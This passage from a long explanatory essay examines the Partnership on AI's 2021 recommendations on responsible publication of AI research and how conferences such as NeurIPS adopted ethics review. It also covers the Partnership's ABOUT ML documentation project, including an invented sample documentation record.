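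The study may understate the effect of the flags because it could not count abandoned projects. The flags also covered issues like privacy and fairness, so the study is only indirect evidence about downstream consequences. Still, a supervisor who raises a concern in the first month can change the research itself, while a concern that a reviewer raises at the end will often lead only to a new paragraph in the paper.

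On its project page, the Partnership on AI noted that incentives could bias an organisation's review of its own work towards publishing or withholding it. Academics need publications, and a company may gain users by releasing its software first, but it may also want to keep an advance from its competitors. Researchers are tempted to avoid cumbersome reviews, and small organisations may not be able to afford them. The Partnership suggested passing low-risk work quickly to save effort for the rest. It also observed that companies rarely publish the details of their reviews, so outsiders often cannot tell whether the companies consider social consequences at all.

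The other recommendation to leaders is to commend people who point out risks. Researchers may keep quiet because they fear losing a grant or a client, having a paper rejected, or seeing a rival publish first while their own work is in review. The Partnership argued that finding a problem early is better for the organisation too, since it may otherwise have to withdraw the research under public criticism.

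This is the least demanding of the six recommendations. Praise from a manager may help a junior researcher who is unsure whether to speak, but it does not make up for a lost publication. The Partnership also did not propose a rule against penalising people who raise concerns. The recommendation is weakest where a risk involves the employer's main business, because the manager who should give the praise also has a reason to want the researcher to stay quiet.

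### What conferences and journals should do

Researchers need formal publications to get jobs, grants and prestige, so conferences and journals can influence what authors write. These venues also have reputations to protect. In 2020 a university press release said that Springer would publish a paper claiming to predict criminality from photographs of faces. A large group of researchers and other experts protested in an open letter. Springer replied that the paper had only been under consideration for a conference, which had rejected it.

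The fifth recommendation is to make discussion of consequences part of ordinary peer review. A conference may ask for a separate statement or supplementary material, or let authors discuss consequences anywhere in the paper. Reviewers then assess how broad, deep and relevant the discussion is and whether it cites suitable work, much as they already check that authors know the earlier literature. A poor discussion counts against the paper, and reviewers tell the authors what is missing.

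Under the sixth recommendation, a separate group of experts from several disciplines, rather than the reviewers, decides whether research is too dangerous to publish. These experts consider papers that someone has flagged as a significant risk but that are otherwise good enough to accept. They first look for a way to publish, for example by removing sensitive details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to people they have vetted. If no such measure is enough, they can recommend withholding the paper.

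NeurIPS had tried something similar in 2020. According to Prunkl and colleagues, ordinary reviewers could flag ethical concerns, and 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a pool of ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statements or removed problematic datasets. Thirteen papers is few for a conference with over 11,000 submissions, so the work for experts may be manageable if reviewers flag sparingly. But a busy reviewer may miss a dangerous paper.

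Reviewers may find it hard to grade discussions of consequences consistently. The Partnership expected norms to develop over time and endorsed a proposal from Prunkl and colleagues that conferences provide guidance and example statements. One risk of providing examples is that authors may copy them.

The example of computer security, which the Partnership described as a field with established norms, is only somewhat encouraging. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) covers 1,154 papers from four leading security conferences in 2024, of which 839 did not discuss ethics. Most of the technical papers that did discuss it focused on how the authors had disclosed flaws to the parties affected. Some of the 839 may have raised no ethical issue, but a field can evidently have a good procedure for reporting flaws without its researchers routinely writing about consequences.

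A separate review also has power over a paper only while its authors want that conference to accept it. In the review histories that Nishi and colleagues read, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them from later versions. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so reviewers at the next conference might easily miss it. Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethical flags when they resubmit. The 2021 recommendations include no such rule, and a team whose paper an expert panel has turned down can try another conference or post it online.

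### Two rules that connect the recommendations

The Partnership asked authors to concentrate on the capability their own work adds, and to cite a thorough discussion of the risks it shares with other research. For example, all researchers who improve facial recognition share the risk that someone will use it for questionable surveillance. If each of them described that risk from the beginning, the results would be repetitive and superficial. Original reflection should be proportional to the contribution, so a small improvement may need only a short statement with a citation, while a breakthrough needs a substantial discussion. Reviewers should apply the same standard.

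Papers on face swapping show the difference this could make. In *FSGAN*, Nirkin, Keller and Hassner (2019) presented a method that worked on new faces without fresh training for each pair of people. They addressed what the method added, acknowledging that it opened face swapping to non-experts, and argued for publishing anyway so that others could develop detectors and lawmakers could set policy. *FSGANv2* (2022), on an improved version, repeated the passage almost word for word, including the point about non-experts, although the earlier method had already opened face swapping to them. *VFace* (2026) has a more general statement that acknowledges "misleading or harmful media" and encourages safeguards.

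By contrast, *Adaptive Identity Anchoring* (2026), which proposes better training data for face-swapping systems, includes the kind of reflection the Partnership wanted. According to its ethics statement, the method would remove the over-smoothed skin that often lets viewers recognise synthetic faces. People who build detectors can therefore see which clue may stop working.

The proportionality rule works less well for the gradual progress that Ovadya and Whittlestone had warned about. If ten teams each make a small improvement, each may write two sentences and cite the same old discussion, and nobody assesses their combined effect.

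The Partnership on AI partly anticipated this. In a footnote, it accepted that a small advance could push a harmful technology past a tipping point and into wide use. It thought the separate expert review should handle such cases, because having authors repeat familiar harms adds little. But it thought authors should discuss the effects of scale if their paper's contribution is to make a technology vastly more scalable. This approach makes sense, but the review depends on someone recognising the tipping point and sending the paper to the experts.

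The other design choice is to grade the discussion separately from judging how dangerous the work is. Suppose two teams have equally risky methods, but one describes in detail how a criminal could use its work while the other mentions vague concerns about misuse. If the same reviewers graded the discussion and rejected papers for the dangers it revealed, the frank team's paper would be more likely to be rejected, and authors would learn to write vaguely. With separate reviews, the frank team gets credit for a good discussion, and the experts can examine both methods using information from outside the papers.

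This separation gives authors better reasons to be candid than the risk scores proposed by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, but it does not fully protect them. The Partnership did not settle who flags a paper for expert review. If ordinary reviewers do it, as at NeurIPS in 2020, they will probably notice the risks the frank team described and may overlook the other paper. The Partnership cautioned only against judging a paper "solely" by the severity of the risks its author had identified, so an honest account of those risks can still start the process that ends in rejection.

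### A face-swapping method, from idea to publication

To see how the six recommendations fit together, suppose a university team wants to swap faces during a live video call, using a single photograph of the person being imitated. Current research is close to this. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that swaps faces in video at 20 frames a second on one consumer graphics card.

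The head of the laboratory acts first, so the recommendations do not take effect in numerical order. At the planning stage, the professor asks what could go wrong (recommendation 3). Someone suggests that a fraudster could pass a bank's remote identity check or call a victim while posing as a relative. The team looks for safeguards. Ovadya and Whittlestone list several for systems that can impersonate people, including asking the person imitated for consent, embedding a watermark, keeping a central record of altered videos and not trying to defeat detectors. The team decides to add a watermark and to build a detector alongside the main system.

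Over the following months, the researchers hold seminars on the project (recommendation 2) and invite a fraud investigator. Using a prompt from the Partnership on AI's project page, participants imagine that an assistant approaches their desk in shock two weeks after publication, and say what has happened. One answers that an abusive former partner has used the system to make sexual videos. The team had considered only fraud, so it now looks for someone who works with victims of such abuse.

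Shortly before the conference deadline, a doctoral student finds that ordinary video compression destroys the watermark. The professor thanks the student in front of the group and postpones the submission (recommendation 4). If another team publishes first, the student's paper will be less original because the student was honest about the problem.

The team then writes the paper with the additional information (recommendation 1). A real example is *ALADDIN* (Shchekotov, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method that swaps faces in still images in a single step, where the best earlier systems needed many. The researchers explain that their interest comes from identity verification, where companies need realistic fakes to train and test detectors. They acknowledge that a one-step method makes misuse at scale cheaper. They also disclose that one of them works for Sumsub, an identity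 verification company that supported the research with a donation.

The computing figures from Shchekotov and colleagues are useful for estimating the potential for misuse. Most of the training took about four and a half hours on four high-end processors, compared with almost 13 days on four processors of an older type for the strongest earlier system. Training was this quick because they started from FLUX, an existing large image generator. Their figure excludes the computing used to train FLUX, but anyone else with access to it could do the same, so a small group could probably afford to copy the method.

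When the imaginary team submits its paper, the ordinary reviewers check whether it discusses live impersonation from one photograph (recommendation 5), and would give a low mark to a page about deepfakes in general. They find the discussion good and the technical work strong, but one of them flags the paper as risky. A panel with experts in computer vision, fraud and online abuse then reviews it (recommendation 6). The panel recommends publishing the paper and the detector, and giving the trained model only to researchers the team has vetted.

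Shchekotov and colleagues chose a similar staged release for their own method. They first released a classifier that recognises images made with this method, though it does not detect deepfakes in general. They also made the code public, but the trained model will be available only for research, under terms that forbid impersonation, fraud and non-consensual content. If the public code is enough to repeat the training, a capable fraudster needs only the data, access to FLUX and some hours of computing. The restrictions would then mostly stop people who lack the skill to train a model themselves, though there are still many such people.

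### The risks that the Partnership acknowledged

The Partnership on AI applied its own advice to the white paper and listed six ways in which the recommendations could do harm. Its general reply was that the recommendations were a first step, and that people should try them, see what drawbacks they have and adjust them.

These tasks take time away from research, and many peer reviewers already have too much to do. The Partnership suggested a database of experts who could help. This might make reviewers easier to find, but it would not help authors with a deadline. The Partnership also noted that some outside experts might have no employer willing to pay for their time. It did not estimate the total cost.

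Researchers may come to resent the process as box-ticking, particularly if reviews are slow, decisions seem arbitrary or senior people do not take part. The reply to this concern is mainly a list of such mistakes to avoid, but avoiding one can make another more likely. Clear rules, for instance, make decisions look less arbitrary but are also easier to satisfy without thought.

People may feel a false sense of security, believing they have covered every risk when they have missed a serious one. The Partnership recommended continuing to think about consequences as the research develops, instead of relying on a single evaluation. The 153 ICLR resubmissions in which authors mainly changed the wording suggest a related danger, that a better discussion can make unchanged research look safer.

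**Perverse incentives.** Authors may hide serious risks, and companies may discuss minor ones to distract attention from their main business. The separate reviews are meant to make authors less tempted to hide risks, but they do less to deter companies. Authors may also play down their contribution so that they have less to write. The Partnership offered no remedy for this, but authors usually need to stress their contribution to get a paper accepted. A detailed account of possible misuse could also give criminals ideas, so the Partnership suggested that reviewers see the full discussion and that authors remove sensitive parts before publication.

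**Curbs on openness.** Researchers may feel pressure to choose only projects with an obvious social benefit, although much valuable technology has come from basic research that had no obvious benefit. Reviewers may also reject harmless work because they misunderstand it. The Partnership's answer was to reserve restrictions for rare cases and continually reassess the balance.

**Subjectivity.** People and cultures weigh the same risk differently. Because most AI papers are in English, less fluent authors may struggle to explain a subtle ethical point. The Partnership proposed more discussion at conferences and suggested that workshops could accept stories or parables as well as formal statements. It also recommended checking research against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The declaration gives reviewers from different countries a common reference, but it cannot help them judge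 how likely a harm is, which is the difficult question for many papers.

### What the paper left for later

The largest gap was still the lack of agreement on which research is risky. To fill it, the Partnership on AI proposed a set of risk levels like those that biologists use. Its incomplete list of warning signs included work that:

- makes some activity vastly more scalable;
- affects vulnerable communities or uses protected characteristics, such as race;
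- makes a significant advance in a contentious area;
- departs radically from common methods;
- enables the impersonation of people or of human abilities;
- could infringe human rights or civil liberties, or weaken institutions.

The imaginary face-swapping method has at least three of these features: it enables impersonation, works at scale and advances a contentious field. The Partnership stressed that such research is not bad in itself but should get more scrutiny. It did not say how many warning signs a paper needs, or how strong they must be, before it goes to the experts. Each conference would have to set its own threshold for separate review, and authors could look for the most lenient one. The Partnership noted that journals that published stem cell research had been able to follow an international scientific society in writing their ethical guidelines, whereas AI had no comparable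 consensus.

It also left open whether AI should have a national advisory body like the US biosecurity board, and how to give researchers better guidance and examples.

The Partnership had also not yet reconciled the practices of universities and companies. Many AI researchers work for both, but companies do not always release their data or code. The Partnership suggested that authors might disclose their funding more explicitly and report any changes their employer had made to a paper, but it had not worked out how to enforce this.

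The white paper contains little about products. In AI, the same company may publish a method and sell it soon afterwards, without clearly separating the two. The Partnership called for common safety procedures for deployment, citing aviation as an industry that already had them. It returned to this task in 2023 with its guidance on foundation models.

### Who wrote it, and whom it bound

Rosie Campbell, a member of the Partnership's staff, led the project and the writing. The acknowledgements list nine outside people who made significant contributions, from organisations including Google, the software company ServiceNow, Lancaster University, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Another 20 people gave feedback, including employees of DeepMind, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three of the 20, Carina Prunkl, Carolyn Ashurst and Markus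 Anderljung, had co-written the study of impact statements that the Partnership cited repeatedly. Lancaster University's catalogue entry for the Partnership on AI paper lists Campbell and Joseph Lindley, a design researcher at Lancaster, as the paper's authors and marks it as not refereed.

None of these people committed their employers to anything. According to the acknowledgements, the paper should not be read as the view of any member of the Partnership, and contributors did not necessarily speak for their employers. The paper has no signatories, no deadline for putting the recommendations into practice and no request for progress reports. Organisations that wanted help using it could email an address on the project page.

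## What became of the publication recommendations

Much of what conferences do today matches the Partnership's white paper, but most of it started earlier or came from other people. NeurIPS had already been asking authors about the social consequences of their work for a year when the Partnership published its six recommendations in May 2021. In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed using peer review to make researchers confront the harms of their work. The Partnership acknowledged that its fifth recommendation built on this proposal. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) says the 2020 NeurIPS requirement mirrored it too.

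### The impact statements of 2020

The statements that NeurIPS required in 2020 did not count towards the page limit. The conference was less clear about whether they could affect a paper's acceptance. It promised in its FAQ that it would not reject any paper solely because of the statement, but warned in its call for papers that it might reject submissions on ethical grounds.

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted a paper that year. Most of the 37 spent less than two hours on their broader impact statement, and 31 wrote it without help from outside their team. More than three-quarters thought reviewers had ignored it, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge it. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued having to think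 about broader impact. 92% said examples would have helped, and the Partnership later urged conferences to provide them. The survey circulated on email lists and social media, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words and ranged from "Not applicable" to 4,337 words in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, which NeurIPS allowed for very theoretical work. The share was 25% among theory papers and 1% among papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The statements averaged 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative words, though Ashurst and colleagues called this count a crude proxy.

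Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 statements chosen at random. The most common themes were efficiency (in 30% of statements), bias (24%), robustness (21%) and privacy (19%). Authors often presented efficiency as good in itself, without explaining who would benefit. Only 18 statements discussed effects on the media, such as fake video. Theorists disagreed about whether the exercise applied to them. In 27 statements, they cited the theoretical nature of their work as a reason to expect no consequences, or no harmful ones, while in 30 they described possible indirect effects.

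One team in the sample wrote that its method was unlikely to help anyone misuse the technology because it improved existing capabilities without adding a radically new one. The Partnership later advised writing less about small advances, and this example shows how easily researchers can use that advice to justify writing almost nothing.

These studies give a reasonably accurate account of what authors wrote, but they cannot show whether writing it changed any research. Ashurst and colleagues thought one year, with little guidance, was too short a trial to judge what such statements could achieve, but NeurIPS did not run a second trial.

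### From a statement to a checklist

On 26 March 2021, six weeks before the white paper appeared, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. The organisers explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. The checklist covered reproducibility, research ethics and whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. In the white paper, the Partnership called the checklist a positive step, but neither organisation has recorded that the Partnership had any part in the decision.

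NeurIPS moved away from one practice that the Partnership was about to recommend. The white paper suggested that conferences might need to be flexible about length, and gave the 2020 exemption from the page limit as an example. From 2021 the discussion counted towards the limit. Authors got an extra page but could use it for anything, so a paragraph about misuse now competed for space with another experiment. The rule still applied in 2026, when the main text could run to nine pages, according to the conference handbook (NeurIPS, 2026).

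Authors must still complete the checklist, though they need not include a separate section on impacts. The checklist's question about impacts now covers positive as well as negative effects. *ARA* (2026), which presents an automated method for checking whether research can be reproduced, answered yes and pointed to its discussion of how the method could help overworked reviewers and what AI might do to the social contract behind peer review.

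The fifth recommendation was that reviewers mark a paper down for a poor discussion of consequences. NeurIPS has adopted a milder version. It encourages reviewers to use the checklist and point out missing issues, but tells them that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper. It also tells them to reward authors for being open about negative effects. This addresses the Partnership's worry that honesty would count against authors, but there is little penalty for a careless answer.

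*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) describes the NeurIPS checklist as long and tedious, and argues that it makes ethics look like bureaucracy and keeps the discussion from readers. NeurIPS now publishes the checklist with each accepted paper, but places it after the references and appendices.

The first recommendation also asked authors to report the computing they used. The NeurIPS code of ethics lists a description of the computing needed to train a model as one of several ways to make results reproducible, alongside releasing the code, data or model itself. An author can therefore satisfy that clause without giving a figure for computing. The conference is stricter about financial disclosure, which the Partnership had listed as unfinished work. Authors must disclose outside funding and competing interests from the previous 36 months in accepted papers.

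### Ethics review at the conferences

Separate expert review, the sixth recommendation, also began before the white paper, with the NeurIPS pilot of 2020. Prunkl and colleagues reported that the conference rejected four of the 13 papers sent to ethics advisers. But *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) states that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. Both accounts can be right if the four papers had other weaknesses.

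The 2021 review is the best documented. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers recruited 105 ethics reviewers, many from outside machine learning. Ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, and the organisers aimed to give each flagged paper two ethics reviews. They accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes, and all eight met the condition. They rejected one because its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions.

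Only 52 of the flagged papers raised concerns about inappropriate applications and impact, the category most relevant to downstream consequences. The others raised issues such as privacy, plagiarism and legal compliance. The organisers described the process as educational, and reviewed flagged papers even if they were unlikely to be accepted. The Partnership had proposed a narrower process, in which a panel would review papers that were good enough to publish but possibly too dangerous.

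The ethics flags were unreliable. As part of a wider experiment, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they had only three in common. Reviewers flagged some papers because they disliked how the results were presented, and missed others about generating fake faces or voices, which the organisers found late by searching for keywords. The ethics reviewers also disagreed with each other, and in about a third of the cases with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw no ethical issue. An expert panel of the kind the Partnership wanted can only assess the papers that reach it, so flagging may need more attention than the panel.

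Ethics review has nevertheless lasted. NeurIPS (2023) reported 474 flagged papers in 2022 and 502 in 2023, about 4% of submissions each year. The 2026 ICML reviewer form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), has an optional ethics flag and a list of categories, including inappropriate applications. Nishi and colleagues counted 107 flagged submissions at ICLR in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026, though the conference also grew.

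The panels have less power than the Partnership had in mind. In its call for 2026 ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each to take up to five papers and described the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive. Ethics reviewers can suggest changes to a paper but cannot reject it. The programme chairs can reject one in rare cases of gross violation, and in the past they have invited authors to revise and resubmit. NeurIPS refuses some research outright, including work whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

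Computer security conferences are stricter, at least on paper. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) compared the 2026 rules of six of them and found that all six can reject a paper for breaking their ethics requirements. But none strictly requires authors to discuss misuse, the subject that most concerned the Partnership. Two ask for it conditionally or encourage it, and the other four have no such rule.

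Nishi and colleagues also asked 25 authors for interviews about the process, but only three agreed. One called peer review an "editorial process", and another, who had rewritten the abstract and introduction but left the methods essentially unchanged, compared it to a coin flip. Three interviews are weak evidence, but the answers fit the finding that most authors kept the methods that reviewers had questioned. The researchers' proposed remedy, confidential disclosure of earlier ethics flags, would need care at NeurIPS, which tells reviewers not to look for a paper's previous reviews because those could reveal who wrote it.

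### What can be traced to the Partnership

The clearest case of influence is at the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which announced in a 2021 editorial that it would ask for an ethical statement when research involves identifying people or related sensitive data. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022), an article led by the Partnership's staff, reports that the editorial cited the white paper. The citation does not show that the journal acted because of the white paper, which someone from the journal had helped to write. The rule is also narrower than the white paper's recommendation, which covered all AI research.

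The white paper's influence is harder to trace at NeurIPS. When the conference adopted a code of ethics for 2023, Bengio, Luccioni and Raji thanked a long list of individuals in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* but did not mention the Partnership. The code advises safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse, to control who uses them and how. This is close to the white paper's advice on staged and restricted release, but OpenAI had already made that idea familiar with GPT-2. NeurIPS's further reading on societal impact includes the Partnership's later framework on synthetic media but not its white paper on publication.

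Other organisations were working on the same problem. NAACL, a conference on language processing, ran its own ethics review in 2021 and accepted seven papers conditionally, mostly asking for details about studies involving people, according to its *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021). *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) notes that the US National Academies called in 2022 for conferences to review the ethical and social implications of computing research. The conferences would probably have much the same rules even if the Partnership had published nothing.

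Stanford University came closest to the third recommendation, early review by research leaders. It requires AI researchers who apply for certain funds to identify risks to society and explain how the project's design will reduce them. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues argued in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) that conference requirements come too late, after researchers have settled on their data and models. Their paper appeared a month after the Partnership's, so the two groups almost certainly reached the idea separately. Stanford withholds the money from researchers who skip the review, a means of enforcement that the Partnership's version lacks.

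The two recommendations about laboratory culture are much harder to check. Two years after the white paper, the researchers whom Do and Jiang interviewed still rarely considered unintended consequences, which suggests the second recommendation had not yet changed ordinary practice much. Outsiders can hardly see whether managers commend staff who point out risks, which is the fourth recommendation.

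### What companies publish

In 2021, the Partnership on AI noted that companies kept their internal reviews secret, except for Google, which was open about its reviews only at a high level. At the end of 2022, Srikumar and colleagues still listed the lack of transparency in corporate review among the field's concerns, but noted that some company research teams had begun to introduce ethics reviews and share what they learned.

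Companies took the 2020 impact statements at least as seriously as universities did. Ashurst and colleagues found that 7% of papers written entirely by company researchers opted out, against 11% of purely academic ones, although the company figure represents only eight papers. OpenAI's statement on GPT-3 covered misuse, fairness and energy use, and the paper credited the people who had analysed threats.

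OpenAI disclosed much less about its next major model. It withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute from its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. The report also described the model's risks at length. OpenAI thus followed the part of the first recommendation about consequences and rejected the part about computing. Because OpenAI published the report itself, no conference could ask it to disclose more.

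OpenAI gave both reasons together, so outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered. The Partnership on AI had foreseen this difficulty. Training compute is an especially awkward case because the figure that helps people assess the risk of misuse also helps a competitor plan a similar model.

### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

A recent decision to withhold research has a clearer safety reason. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They do not consider the weaknesses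 an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect a newer set of US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

Anthropic had handled similar research differently a few months earlier. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which it published in July 2026, described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, whereas the December weaknesses are in cryptography that people rely on now. A wish to hide its methods from competitors would have given Anthropic reason to keep quiet both times, so the danger to existing systems better explains the difference.

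The decision most resembles the sixth recommendation, on separate review of risky work. The companies disclosed that the weaknesses exist and which standards are safe, but withheld what an attacker would need. However, they consulted a government rather than a conference's or journal's expert panel. That government has more than one interest in the matter because its National Security Agency both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes.

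The case also partly follows the third recommendation, because both companies test what their models can do in cryptography before releasing them. But the nearest precedent is coordinated disclosure in computer security, which the Partnership had studied but did not turn into a separate recommendation. The companies argue, as security researchers do, that finding a weakness early gives defenders time. Here defenders have to move to different cryptography rather than just install a patch, and Anthropic and OpenAI expect their own moves to take until the first half of 2027.

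Secrecy has caused problems. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the companies and the government coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. Secrecy also limits what other researchers can check. After Anthropic's July announcement, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post, explained that anyone could test an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code, while subtler results might need a machine-checked proof and experts to confirm that it proves the right thing. Outside cryptographers cannot do either with a method they have not seen. Without the discovery dates, they also cannot work out how much earlier the government was warned than everyone else.

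The joint statement does not mention the Partnership or its white paper. The companies appealed instead to best practice in cryptography. Membership does not explain their choices, which were the same even though OpenAI is a partner and Anthropic is not.

### The end of the project

The Partnership hired for this work before the white paper. Its undated advertisement, *Publication Norms Research Fellow*, offered a post of six to 12 months interviewing researchers, studying other fields and creating resources for people facing publication decisions. The wording dates it to 2020, since it places the new NeurIPS requirement "earlier this year" and OpenAI's staged release "last year". The Partnership later marked the position as filled.

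After May 2021 the project continued mainly through meetings. The Partnership held a public panel that year and brought conference organisers together in 2022. In December 2022 Srikumar and colleagues published their article, which reads as a sequel to the white paper. They reported that most conferences and journals had not yet started ethics review, and that evidence about existing efforts came almost entirely from NeurIPS 2020. They asked for more research on whether the reviews work, for trials in more branches of AI, and for regular meetings where organisers could compare results. They also suggested that conferences could begin with voluntary reviews, which would give authors less reason to game the process.

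Rosie Campbell, who had led the white paper and by then worked at OpenAI, was one of the article's 11 authors. Four months later the Partnership held its first workshop on releasing foundation models, and deployment became its main subject in this area. None of the programmes it listed in 2026 is named for research publication.

The Partnership has not formally closed the project. In September 2026 its web page still presented the 2021 white paper as the project's result. The page also still described the idea of a future pool of experts who would advise laboratories on difficult publication decisions under confidentiality agreements. The Partnership suggested that it could run the pool itself, and that laboratories following the advice might earn a stamp of approval.

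## ABOUT ML: documenting machine learning systems

In 2019, the Partnership began a separate project on the machine learning systems that organisations build, buy and use, rather than on research papers. AIhub's *The Partnership on AI launches initiative to enhance machine learning transparency* (2019) announced the project, whose full name is Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine Learning Lifecycles, or ABOUT ML. It concerns what developers should document about a system, and for whom. The Partnership later described the extra disclosure it wanted in research papers as a complement to this work.

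A bank that buys a credit-scoring model usually cannot tell by inspecting it whose records the developers trained it on or whether they tested it on young applicants, so the bank has to rely on the developers' documentation. The Partnership on AI found no agreement on which documentation practices worked best or what information developers should disclose, so each team that wanted to be more open had to work this out alone.

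Researchers had already proposed several documentation formats. A datasheet answers a list of questions about a dataset, such as why its creators made it and how they collected the data. A model card describes one trained model, including its intended uses, test results and limitations. A factsheet, IBM's proposal, covers a complete AI service and resembles a supplier's declaration that a product conforms to a standard.

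The people behind these formats wanted to combine them. According to the Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Origin Story*, Hanna Wallach, Meg Mitchell, Jenn Wortman Vaughan and Timnit Gebru, whose work included datasheets and model cards, held a series of meetings around 2018. Wallach and Mitchell then suggested that the Partnership continue the work. Francesca Rossi and Kush Varshney of IBM approached the Partnership with a similar idea, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft also pressed for a single programme. Rossi and Horvitz had both sat on the Partnership's first board, and their companies were among its founders.

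### How the drafts came about

Jingying Yang led the project at first, and Deb Raji and Alice Xiang edited the first draft, called version 0. In five chapters, it summarised recommendations from published research, with a primer on machine learning and an appendix of questions. The Partnership invited anyone to comment and planned to release version 1 in early 2020.

A steering committee considered the comments in batches and guided the revisions. It included dozens of experts, researchers and practitioners from partner organisations. The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, which resulted from this process, compares the method to the way engineers write internet standards. The committee approves new versions by "rough consensus", an Internet Engineering Task Force practice that lets a group go ahead without unanimity.

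The committee's members came mostly from organisations that were already partners, so the Partnership also sought the views of people whom technology policy tends to overlook. The Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington ran panels for it in late 2019, using a method called Diverse Voices. The Partnership made the edits based on the panels' comments last before a release, which made them harder to remove afterwards but meant closing public comment on the text for several months. Most of the changes in version 1 came from the panels, and they mainly made the document easier to read, for example by adding boxes that explain technical terms.

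The committee met in April 2021 to prepare version 1 for release, more than a year later than planned. Even then, the Partnership called its suggestions "preliminary". It planned to study current practice next, run pilots and collect data from them. It would declare something a best practice and promote it as an industry norm only when it had enough evidence.

### The questions, from first dataset to last update

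Most of the questions come directly from the earlier formats. The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Process Guide* arranges them by stage, so a team can answer each one while the people who know the answer are still working on that stage.

**Specification and data.** The team records why it is creating a dataset, who is paying for it and what tasks it should not be used for. Colleagues can then compare any proposed new use with the original purpose. The team also describes how it collected the data, whether people consented, what it removed during cleaning, and who labelled the examples, with their instructions and pay. These details can affect results. For instance, labellers asked to identify abusive online comments may mark harmless jokes as insults if they are unfamiliar with the dialect.

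The team names the model's intended users and uses, and the uses it has ruled out. It explains technical choices such as the model's structure and the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. If the system will inform high-stakes decisions, the Partnership on AI also asks the team to explain how the outputs convey uncertainty.

**Training.** Developers list the training data, software versions, hardware, settings, training time and amount of computing used. This helps others reproduce the model or find out why it performs worse in use than in training. Developers who cannot share their training data may describe its general make-up instead.

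The record of a system's evaluation should include the test data, the method and the results, both for separate groups, such as women and older people, and for overlapping ones, such as older women. Developers should also explain how they checked for overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

A model that passes its own tests may still fail when a company connects it to other software. The Partnership on AI therefore asks how errors from several models might combine, where the system runs, what it logs and how well it withstands deliberate attacks. The documentation also names the person responsible for updates after deployment, and states what triggers an update and whether users can still get the old version.

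The Partnership on AI wrote the ABOUT ML guidelines for models built on fixed datasets, and considered them less suitable for systems that keep learning from a stream of new data. It also recommends tailoring documentation to its readers, with more technical detail for engineers and short texts for ordinary users. An auditor of a high-stakes system needs far more than a single page.

### A sample record

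The record below is for an invented system. A housing association receives thousands of repair requests and wants software to put the dangerous ones, such as gas leaks, at the top of the list.

| Stage | Question | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | What is it for? | Ranking written repair requests by urgency, for maintenance staff |
| Specification | What is it not for? | Refusing repairs or assessing tenants |
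| Data | Where did the data come from? | 48,000 requests sent from 2021 to 2024, with names removed |
| Data | Who labelled it? | Six maintenance workers, in paid hours |
| Data | What is missing? | Telephone requests, which older tenants make more often |
| Training | What did training involve? | A small text classifier, 40 minutes on one graphics card |
| Evaluation | How well does it work? | It found 551 of 600 urgent requests in the test data (92%) |
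| Evaluation | Do results differ between groups? | English: 470 of 500 (94%). Other languages: 81 of 100 (81%) |
| Deployment | What if it is wrong? | Staff read every request by the end of the next working day |
| Maintenance | When does it need an update? | When it finds under 90% of urgent requests in a monthly check, or after 12 months, whichever is earlier |
| Maintenance | Who is responsible? | The head of repairs, or the deputy if the post is empty |

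The overall figure of 92% does not show a serious weakness. The system misses 19% of urgent requests in languages other than English, compared with 6% of those in English. With this record, the head of repairs could tell staff to read requests in other languages first. The update rule follows the Partnership's advice to combine a date with a measure of performance, because a team that promises only a date may miss it and face complaints.

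### Who benefits and who pays
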